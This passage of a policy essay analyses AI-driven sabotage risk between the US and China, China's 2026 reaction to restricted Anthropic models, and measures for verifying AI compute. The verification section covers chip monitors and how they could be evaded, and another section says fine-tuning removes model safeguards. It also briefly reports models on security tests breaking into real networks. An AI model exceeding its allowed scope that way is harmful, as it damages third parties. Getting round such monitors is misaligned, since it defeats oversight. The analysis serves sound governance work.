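Sabotage also risks a wider war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and he and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think these objections apply to the race for superintelligence itself, which would tempt states to attack even if no one had named that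 temptation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) supports them on that point with a simple game in which both countries would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other if they play only once. But Root also finds that adding preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable, as the critics fear.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. They are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that the option of sabotage has some value to a rival without giving it much assurance.

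Mazarr's alternative is to make attack pointless. The United States and China would promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and the United States would disperse, conceal and harden its own AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry and draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Their approach would protect data centres so that they survive an attack, as hardened missile silos are meant to, whereas MAIM would leave them vulnerable, as the ABM Treaty left most cities.

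Which comparison fits depends largely on how AI develops. Mazarr expects many small steps, with big gains in some fields and few in others, so that no single moment would be worth a war. If he is right, a rival loses little when sabotage becomes impossible. If one state could pull far ahead within months, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, sabotage might be the rival's last chance to avoid domination, and even a peaceful government would not want to lose that option.

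### A closing window

Hardening can be dangerous while it is under way, even if it would make everyone safer once complete. Suppose a rival expects to lose 50 if the holder's project succeeds. Sabotage would have a downside of 25 for the rival, counting the risk of retaliation, but would avert the whole loss of 50 if it succeeded.

- With a 60% chance of success, sabotage is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30. That exceeds the cost of 25, so it pays.
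- After the holder hardens its data centres, the chance falls to 10%. Sabotage is then worth 0.1 × 50 = 5, and it no longer pays.

Sabotage is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 50%. Hardening that lowers the chance well below 50% deters an attack, as missile silos did. But if the holder announces the work a year in advance, the rival knows it has a year left in which sabotage is worth attempting.

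The announcement can provoke a rival that would otherwise have waited. Suppose the expected loss of 50 reflects a 50% chance that the holder means to dominate the rival, a loss of 100, and a 50% chance that the holder is harmless. The rival will know which in a year. If it attacks now, it gains 30 − 25 = 5 on average. If it waits and the data centres stay exposed, it can attack only if the holder turns out to be hostile, for a gain of 0.6 × 100 − 25 = 35. That happens half the time, so waiting is worth 17.5. If the holder finishes hardening the data centres within the year, waiting is worth nothing, because sabotage is no longer worthwhile even against a hostile holder (0.1 × 100 is less than 25).

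| What happens to the data centres over the year | Value of sabotage now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| They stay exposed | 5 | 17.5 |
| The holder finishes hardening them | 5 | 0 |

In the second case the rival attacks at once, and half the time it attacks a holder that meant no harm.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts this sort of behaviour when it describes rivals acting before a window closes. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that a state that hardened its project while refusing transparency and negotiations would confirm its "belligerent intentions". That is too strong, because a holder might harden a site out of fear of terrorists, or because it has read about MAIM and wants to protect the site from attack. Still, a 50% chance that the holder is hostile is enough for the rival in the example to act.

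The holder can try to avoid provoking sabotage in three ways. It can harden early, before the project frightens the rival. At a 60% chance of success, sabotage that sets the rival back 25 is worthwhile only if its expected loss is above about 42, so a rival that expected to lose 30 would not attempt it. The holder can also threaten retaliation severe enough to raise that 25 above 30, though the rival has to believe the threat. Or it can harden in secret, which gives the rival no warning but may convince it, if it finds out, that the holder had something to hide.

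It is uncertain how often real governments would reason like this. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make such wars more or less likely. As *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes, experts disagree widely about how great the danger is, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are at the high end.

### When the rival can no longer look inside

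The rival in the example was willing to wait only because it would learn more within the year. If the data centres stay exposed but the rival can't find out what the holder is doing, waiting is worth at most 5, the same as attacking now, and any fear that it might lose the chance to attack later makes attacking now the better choice. Secrecy leaves the rival 12.5 worse off and takes away a harmless holder's best protection, which is that the rival can see it is harmless.

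Hardening a missile silo protected it from attack without hiding it from satellites. A satellite can show a data centre's size and roughly how much heat it gives off, but not what the chips are doing. To learn that, a spy needs someone inside or a way into the network, and Arnold points out that a spy who can watch a project is close to being able to steal from it. A holder that shuts out thieves will therefore usually shut out observers too, unless it gives them another way to check.

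Mazarr's plan runs into this difficulty. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI programmes while concealing parts of its own infrastructure. If China adopted the same plan, each country would know less about the other just when he hopes such knowledge will calm them. He also calls for transparency about American intentions, but a rival that cannot see the project has to take those assurances on trust.

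A peaceful state has better grounds to complain about losing the ability to inspect a rival's project than about losing the ability to sabotage it. Sabotage would be just as useful to an aggressor, and no government is obliged to leave its projects vulnerable to it. Inspection that doesn't involve copying the weights deprives the holder only of secrecy, and it could prevent the rival from attacking by mistake.

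## Fourth check: how did China respond to closely guarded American models in 2026?

A peaceful rival could reasonably object to losing the means to repair its networks or to see what the model's holder is doing. Events in 2026 give some evidence of what a real rival objects to. Anthropic kept Mythos from almost everyone, and the US government then kept it from foreigners. China complained, agreed to talks and drafted its own export controls. Chinese officials explained little of this in public, so much of the record depends on anonymous sources.

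### April and May: a refusal and a summit

In April Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public. According to CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, the model could produce a complete, working attack while the company's engineers slept. Anthropic instead gave a preview version to Project Glasswing, a consortium with dozens of members. They could use the model to find *zero-days*, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, and fix them before anyone exploited them. All the members that CFR names are American, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase.

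A representative of a Chinese think tank then pressed Anthropic officials at a closed-door meeting in Singapore to let China use Mythos, and they refused, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. The meeting was unofficial, of a kind that often prepares the way for talks between governments. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. This was an inference about an informal conversation, but the White House National Security Council was alarmed.

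Mythos also helped bring the two governments back to official talks on AI. Until then they had held only one, in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, recalls that the Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions. On 24 April 2026 a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May. American officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted the discussions. According to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, the Chinese embassy in Washington said only that China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risks.

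The summit did little about AI. China announced afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue, but the United States had issued no matching statement when the think tank CSIS published its assessment the following week. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* also reports that when reporters asked Trump whether he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with President Xi Jinping, he replied that Xi had talked about American attacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too." Xi evidently regarded the United States as a state that attacks Chinese networks, and Mythos was likely to make such attacks easier.

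### June and July: restrictions on both sides

In June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos, designed for cybersecurity professionals, and Fable, designed for the general public. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story of 8 July, reports that Washington later lifted the controls on Fable after it gained new safeguards. At that point only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos. The ban covered allies as well as rivals, although the administration's stated worry was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and similar countries would misuse the models.

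According to the same story, China was considering restrictions too. Three people familiar with the discussions said Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said the possible limits covered both open and closed models. One said officials had talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. The officials had not decided anything, and any limits might apply only to future models.

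Two of the sources connected these discussions to American models, saying that the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security firm 360, had said publicly that China needed its own Mythos. His company sells security to the government, so he had a commercial reason to say so, but state media voiced similar fears.

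China had been tightening control over its AI industry before the July story. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. In May, legal experts at a roundtable proposed sorting open-source AI into tiers. Basic tools would require a simple filing, more advanced ones would require a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or foreign use. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. In early June new rules gave the authorities more control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

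### August and September: complaints and a channel

According to a summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese officials thought models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons. The officials also questioned why Anthropic would not let China use Mythos for normal purposes. Beijing was drawing up possible countermeasures, including sanctions on American AI companies, but would use them only if Washington acted against Chinese AI firms. It wanted a friendly atmosphere for Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September.

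A harsher statement came on 30 August from Yuyuantantian, a social media account owned by China's state broadcaster that often signals official thinking. It demanded that, before any substantive talks, the United States prove its own AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also wanted all parties to agree on the line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". It described American proposals for "control" as an attempt to make China accept an order that American companies had helped to define. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) places the post in a longer quarrel, in which Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing national security, and later accused Alibaba of gaining access through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

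The most senior named official to discuss the models was Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry runs both foreign intelligence and the secret police. In mid-September he published an article in the journal of China's internet regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now quickly find large numbers of flaws, link them into an attack path and carry out complex intrusions automatically. He called this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, although SecurityLab had reported in August that the NSA was using Mythos this way.

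Chen listed six AI risks, including hacking. The first was the threat to China's "political security", by which he meant rumours and hostile propaganda that AI makes cheap to produce. He also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an international public good.

Talks still went ahead. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussions left out chip controls. After the Washington summit, both governments confirmed on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Trump was reluctant to go further and did not want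 new guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

### The October draft and what followed

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. It would add 40 entries, 23 of them on AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, lists the main ones. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. It would restrict exports of some advanced chip designs.

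The draft is narrower than the ideas officials discussed in the summer. It does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or academic papers, and it offers simplified licences for open-source exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba could therefore keep expanding abroad while Beijing monitored transfers of the technology itself. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared.

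Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued final rules by early December. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as warm despite the new friction over chips.

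Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview after the meeting in which Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the same interview, he called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

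### What was Beijing reacting to?

Beijing may have reacted to what the American models could do, to Anthropic's refusal to let China use them, to the security around the weights, or to American controls on chips and investment. These causes are easy to confuse because each involves the United States having something that China does not. One way to separate them is to ask what would have resolved each complaint.

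| Possible cause | Chinese words and actions that point to it | What would remove the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The models' abilities | Officials' fear that Washington would use Mythos against China; Chen's warning about automated hacking | Limits on how the holder uses the models |
| Denial of access | The request in Singapore; officials' question about why Anthropic refused; Chen's criticism of "closed-source ecosystems" | Permission to use the models, with the weights still locked away |
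| Protection of the weights | None on record | Weaker security |
| Wider American controls | Yuyuantantian's post; Chen's criticism of export controls; countermeasures held ready in case Washington acts against Chinese firms | Freer trade in chips and technology |

The evidence is strongest that China was responding to the models' abilities. Reuters and Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, independently reported the fear that the United States might use Mythos against China, and Chen published much the same worry under his own name. That fear would be just as reasonable if the weights were unprotected.

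Denying access to a model is different from guarding its weights, though the two can look alike. Anthropic could give a Chinese security firm a login and still keep every copy of the weights in its own data centres. The officials who asked about "normal purposes" seem to have wanted what Glasswing's members had, a chance to find the flaws in their own software first.

There was reason to be suspicious of the request, however, because the same access would also have helped to find flaws in American software. CSIS points to strong evidence, emerging since 2023, that Chinese state hackers have broken into American energy, water and communications networks and could disrupt them in a conflict. Chinese companies could also have used the access for distillation. So the refusal had a defensive purpose, but it still left Chinese networks without the repairs that American ones were getting.

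Nobody on the Chinese side is on record as objecting that the weights are too hard to steal. This is weak evidence that Beijing does not care, because a government that complained would be admitting that it wanted to steal them. Beijing also had little to complain about, since the reported security reviews suggest that a leading intelligence agency could still steal them. American developers restricted who could use Mythos much more successfully than they secured its weights. China's response in 2026 was therefore to a powerful model that it was not allowed to use, and it is almost no evidence of how China would respond to one that it could not steal.

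Chinese experts did bring up the weights when they discussed their own country's models. Geopolitechs reports that some of them feared joint safety tests could be used to spy on Chinese AI companies, and would regard any inspection of a model's internals as crossing a red line. They also doubted whether anyone could verify promises based only on a model's outward behaviour. China might be safer if it could look inside American projects, but these experts would not let Americans look inside Chinese ones.

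The fourth possible cause, the wider controls, appears in almost all the Chinese commentary. Many Chinese analysts doubted that Washington wanted safety for both sides while it was tightening its limits on chips. Some thought the United States tends to seek negotiations when its lead is small and rely on pressure when its lead is large. Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators in July thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race. These commentators expected more controls whatever happened.

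Yet Beijing did not treat chips as its most urgent problem. Chip controls did not come up at the May summit, which MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes partly to China's progress towards making its own chips. Trump had offered to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful but not top-grade chip, but Chinese limits on purchases had reportedly kept any from arriving by May. In November Bessent was still remarking on how few China had ordered. Beijing resented the controls but also used them as a reason to build up its own industry.

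### A spiral, or aims China already had?

China's draft export controls might be the next step in a security dilemma, in which the United States restricts access to its models, China becomes alarmed and restricts access to its own, and each side then sees the other's restrictions as preparation for something worse. But China might have introduced the controls even if the United States had not restricted its models.

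The case for a spiral rests mainly on timing and resemblance. Mythos appeared in April, the United States barred foreigners from it in June, and at about the same time Chinese officials began to discuss barring foreigners from China's best models. Two of Reuters' sources described officials' fear of Mythos in the same conversations. When the draft appeared, the commerce ministry said one purpose of the draft was to prevent misuse of AI, including systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. This closely resembles a description of the American models Chen had named a month earlier.

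But China has revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, and 17 of the 40 new entries have nothing to do with AI. Twelve cover solar power, where Chinese companies lead the world, and five cover biomedicine. Beijing had no reason to restrict solar cell manufacturing technology in response to an American AI model. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times offered a simpler explanation: China used to import most of its advanced technology and now has much of its own to protect. The Manus decision also fits this account, since officials almost certainly began examining the $2 billion takeover before Mythos appeared.

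The Chinese draft also differs from what the United States did in June, when it cut foreigners off from using two models. The draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models but restrict transfers of the technology behind them. If Beijing had simply been copying Washington, it would have kept the limits on access that officials discussed in the summer.

A spiral also requires the United States to respond to China in turn, and there is little sign that it did. The American chip rule of 16 November came a month after the Chinese draft, but it was aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. American officials had their own reasons to close that gap, and nothing suggests that they were responding to the draft.

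The most likely explanation is that Beijing already wanted to keep valuable technology at home, and that Mythos convinced officials to include frontier models. If so, fear of Mythos explains the urgency of the export controls better than their contents. That fear is more evident in China's request for access and its willingness to talk than in the controls.

### The same objection to China's controls

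Chinese officials describe their controls in much the same words that American developers use for their security. The commerce ministry called the revision a regular part of managing trade and said it targeted no country. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) presented it as a way to safeguard national security and protect core technologies. One researcher told Global Times that listing AI technologies would help prevent proliferation.

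All of this may be sincere, but China is open to the same objection that critics make against the United States. The draft would reserve for China the AI agents that serve its armed forces, among other things, and China also attacks foreign networks. Chen's article did not mention these attacks, which Beijing routinely denies. Martin notes that leaked technical documents appear to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. By Møller's standard, which considers a country's whole posture, China can't call its controls purely defensive either.

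Washington's main complaint about Chinese models, though, is that dangerous ones are too easy to get, not that China guards them too closely. Attackers were already using the models Bessent called "dangerous", and anyone can download China's best-known models. Geopolitechs argues that if the United States restricts its most capable models and China does not, criminals and terrorists can get what they want from China, so Washington has reason to want Chinese developers to be stricter. A rival can evidently ask a model's holder to guard it more closely as well as less, and the United States would benefit if China's controls kept the most dangerous systems from spreading.

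### What would settle it

Several kinds of evidence would help to show whether China is reacting to the United States or following its own plans:

- **Early drafts.** If the ministries had written the AI entries before April 2026, Mythos did not cause them, though it may have hurried them along.
- **China's response when Washington relaxes.** A spiral should slow when one side eases off. Washington lifted its controls on Fable by early July, and China published its draft in October anyway. That counts slightly against a spiral, but only slightly, because foreigners still could not use Mythos and the draft was milder than the summer's proposals.
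- **The final rules.** If they are stricter than the draft, and especially if they limit foreigners' use of Chinese models, the chip rule of 16 November may be the reason. If the changes mostly answer Chinese exporters' comments, domestic aims are the better explanation.
- **Where enforcement is tightest.** Fear of American hacking should lead Beijing to concentrate on models that can attack networks. A wish to protect its industries should lead it to concentrate on whatever Chinese companies do best.

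None of these would show whether protecting weights alarms a rival. To find out, the holder would have to change one thing at a time. Suppose Anthropic let vetted Chinese organisations use Mythos to check their own software, while keeping the weights secured. If the complaints stopped, they had been about denied access. If they continued, the cause was more likely the model's abilities or the wider controls. A developer could also raise its security to the SL5 standard without changing what its model can do or who may use it. If Chinese officials then became more alarmed, the added security would be the most likely reason.

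## Choosing measures that make a guarded model less threatening

A holder that intends to guard its model regardless of what its rivals think can still try to ease their fears. A peaceful rival may reasonably fear attacks on its networks, flaws in its software that only the holder's model can find, and not knowing what the holder is building. The holder has five main options, but each addresses only part of the problem.

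### Limits on what the model can do, or may do

A model that could not attack anyone would reassure others most directly, but developers do not know how to make one that is still good at defence. Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find software flaws, and that the skill came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Removing that skill would probably have made the model worse at programming, and therefore at fixing flaws.

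A developer can instead train the model to refuse, which leaves the ability in place. Gekker and colleagues point to research in which training a model on a fairly small number of extra examples removed such safeguards and left its abilities intact. Both a thief and the holder could do this.

The remaining option is to adopt rules on how the model is used. The holder could declare, for example, that it will run the model only on networks whose owners agree. Announcing such a rule is easy, but a state that keeps it gives up the intelligence it could have gathered from foreign networks.

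Rules on use also fall well short of non-offensive defence, which required forces to be structurally unable to attack. An army needs years to rebuild what it has scrapped, but a holder that has promised restraint can reverse that decision without warning, with a single order. Training away the model's refusals takes longer, but a rival gets no warning of that either, because the training happens inside the holder's facilities and looks like any other work from outside.

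A declared rule still has some value. If the holder's legislature writes it into law, the government can escape it only by repealing it in a public vote or making a secret exception that somebody may leak. If China found an American model in one of its networks today, it would have caught Washington in ordinary espionage. If Washington had promised not to do this, the discovery would also show that it had broken its word, which could weaken its position in every other negotiation. A rival might reasonably rely on these constraints in an ordinary year, but probably not in a crisis.

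### Sharing the repairs

The holder can also use the model to make the rival safer without sharing the weights. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for Mythos Preview, shows how much else a holder could share.

Mosk's study, published in November 2026, compares 13 large American firms in the project with 267 Chinese firms that could not join because Anthropic banned Chinese-controlled companies in 2025. For each firm, Mosk counted the software flaws published each month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months either side of the launch. Firms usually publish a flaw together with its fix. Mosk compared the change in one group with the change in the other, which removes the effects of lasting differences between firms, such as size, and of anything that affected every firm in a given month.

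The method would give a misleading result if the two groups were going to diverge anyway. To check, Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had come a year earlier and found no effect. Adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also excludes, barely changed the result. But those firms contributed only ten flaws, so the study provides little evidence about Russia specifically.

| What Mosk measured | Comparison group | Change for firms with access |
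|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | Chinese firms | About 120% more, or 36 extra per firm each month |
| High-impact flaws published | Chinese firms | About 150% more |
| Flaws published, up to May 2026 only | 26 large non-Chinese firms outside the project | About 40% more |
| Share of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication | Chinese firms | Down by about two-thirds, from 1.4% |
| Number of flaws that attackers used | The same 26 non-Chinese firms | No clear change |

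The fall in the share of flaws that attackers used is weak evidence that attacks declined, because the firms published many more flaws that nobody was attacking, which lowers the share even if attacks continue as before. Mosk's figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a modest rise or fall. They show that firms with access found and fixed more flaws, but not yet that anyone suffered fewer break-ins.

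The 40% figure is lower partly because it covers only the first two months, and probably also because the other non-Chinese firms could use strong American models that were on general sale but unavailable to Chinese firms. On a test of writing working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, among the best Chinese models, scored 21.4. The larger gap is the relevant one for a rival that lacks all the American models.

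Even so, a rival left out gets part of the benefit through software that both countries use. That doesn't directly help Chinese-made products, such as routers from Tenda and TOTOLINK, the Chinese firms with the most published flaws. Those products may still benefit indirectly. Independent researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code found fewer flaws there once the firms were searching it with Mythos, and moved to other companies' products. They seem to have found more flaws in Chinese code too, but Mosk bases that estimate on very few people.

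The unpublished flaws should worry Beijing more. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra publications a month across the 13 firms. The two figures cover different groups of organisations, but the gap is still large. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* describes patching as the new bottleneck. Until the fixes arrive, some American companies know about flaws in software that Chinese banks and ministries run, and a Chinese official would want to know who else knows about them.

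Mosk compares Glasswing to an export control because it distributes a strategic technology along geopolitical lines. Anthropic could soften that division without giving any Chinese company access to the model. Its own staff could use the model to search Chinese routers and phones for flaws and report them to the makers. Outsiders already do this by hand. One independent body, acting for researchers, registers 44% of the flaws in the Chinese firms' products that enter the international system.

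Chinese law requires makers to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. If an American laboratory told a Chinese maker about a flaw in code that American products also contained, the Chinese state might learn of it before those products were fixed. The laboratory would have to get the flaw fixed in the American products before telling the Chinese maker.

Supervised access would go further. A Chinese phone maker could submit its private code, and the laboratory's staff could run the model on it and return descriptions of the flaws and fixes for them, but no working attacks. Anthropic has extended Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including Samsung and NATO, so it can evidently run such a scheme across borders. But the phone maker would have to show its code to an American company, and the laboratory would have to watch for attempts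 at distillation.

Neither version tells the rival which flaws the holder has kept to itself.

### Facts that can stay in the open

A model's holder could tell rivals some of what they want to know without helping anyone steal the model. It could publish where its large data centres are, how many chips they have and when it starts a very large training run, while keeping the weights and methods secret. Knowing where a data centre is is not enough to copy the files in it. These disclosures would address the fear that the holder is secretly building something far more powerful.

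Outsiders can already check part of such a declaration. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites may look like ordinary buildings. Using satellite images, permits and company documents, the research group Epoch AI located sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It had looked only for large sites, and an intelligence agency could find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but there could still be hidden sites.

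A site just under the satellites' limit could carry out a substantial training run. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would complete 10^25 operations in about a month. European law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training exceeds that amount. The largest training runs of 2026 are probably far bigger, but better methods keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires.

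Publishing these facts exposes some of the holder's commercial secrets and gives saboteurs a list of targets, although satellites would find most of the big ones anyway. The greater weakness is that observers can learn little from the scale of computing about how it is used. An attack like GPT-6.2 Astra's on the Zero Energy range takes too little computing for anyone to notice from orbit.

Electricity meters can narrow the gap a little. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 possible checks, reports that software could recognise AI training from power use and similar signals with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated. Nobody had systematically tested it against an operator who disguised the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses that harder case using recordings of the current in an Nvidia H200 chip, including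 periods of training hidden in work that the operator declared as answering users. Laboratory experiments on a chip are still very different from monitoring a data centre whose owner wants to cheat.

### Checks built into the chips

To let a rival check more without giving it a chance to steal the model, some researchers propose a machine that watches the chip and tells outsiders only what the two sides have agreed to reveal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, set out such a design, called flexHEG for short, in work commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. It works roughly like this:

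1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip in an enclosure together with a small second computer, the *guarantee processor*. All data going in or out of the chip passes through this processor.
2. The processor keeps track of what the chip does and signs statements about it with a secret key. Many processors can combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. The exact number stays private.
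3. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the key. It can also burn out tiny fuses and ruin the chip.
4. The owners, or a group of states, can load rules into the processor, which then blocks any work that breaks them.

The same device could encrypt a model so that only certain other devices could run it. An American laboratory could then place a model on sealed chips in China, where Chinese engineers could search their own code in private but couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards. That would address the phone maker's objection to supervised access. But it would also give Chinese users a powerful hacking model with only its safeguards to prevent misuse, and perhaps no American government would accept that.

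Gekker and colleagues describe a related device, the *secure weight module*, meant mainly to stop theft, though it would not prevent distillation. It would store the weights in write-once memory and do all its calculations inside a sealed boundary. The chip would have no general-purpose instructions that an intruder could use to read out the weights, and only a narrow connection for questions and answers. Outsiders could check remotely that a module was genuine.

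*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a simpler kind of hardware that already exists, chips from the company Taalas with one model's weights built permanently into the silicon. Such a chip can run only that model, but the manufacturer needed the weights to make it, so someone still has them in a file.

| Check | What a rival could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Usable now |
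| Inspection on site | How many chips there are and how they connect | Usable now |
| Timing a chip's replies to known servers | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term |
| FlexHEG | How much computing a model took to train, or which rules a chip obeys | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Secure weight module | That a device will not release its weights | Probably several years from production |
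| Model built into the silicon | Which model a chip runs | In production |

The timing check relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server within a thousandth of a second, it can be no more than 150 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could run this check for under $1 million over several years. Mechanisms inside the chip are much further off. The same review cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version will work but concede that early ones may have to compromise on security.

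Both sides would also have to trust the device, and a Chinese official would have good reason to suspect one designed in California. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest fitting two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, locking the chip if their outputs differ, and having inspectors test a random sample of finished devices. If a cheat slips 1,000 doctored devices into the supply and inspectors test one device in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one. This helps against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but extracting a model may take only one doctored device, which inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of catching. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude more generally that no single technique protects chips well enough.

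*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding part of this problem by monitoring the data centre's link to the outside world instead of each chip.

Even perfect hardware could enforce only rules that it could check. A chip can count operations, but it cannot easily determine whether the network its model is probing belongs to a customer or to a foreign power company. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a similar difficulty with drones, since a chip can hardly detect that it is flying one, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs. They also consider weapons whose hardware would prove them fit only for defence, but rank the idea among the most speculative in their report.

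They think a state that is behind might prefer limits on the leader's overall advantage, such as caps on computing or guaranteed access to leading models. A cap on computing could be much easier to verify with hardware than a promise of peaceful use. But it would be harder to get the leader to agree to a cap, because the leader would have to give up much of its lead.

### Talking without being able to check

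In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel needs no new technology and costs very little. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as a plan.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text that refers to "SI incidents" and a Chinese text that refers to "AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. Diplomats can accept this difference, but an official who must quickly decide whether something is serious enough to report needs a clearer definition.

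A channel between governments is most useful after an accident. Several accidents happened in the summer of 2026, when models on security tests broke into real organisations. Suppose China finds an American model in a power company's network and thinks there is an even chance that someone sent it deliberately. If Washington says it was an accident, China learns nothing about whether that is true, because Washington would say the same after a deliberate intrusion.

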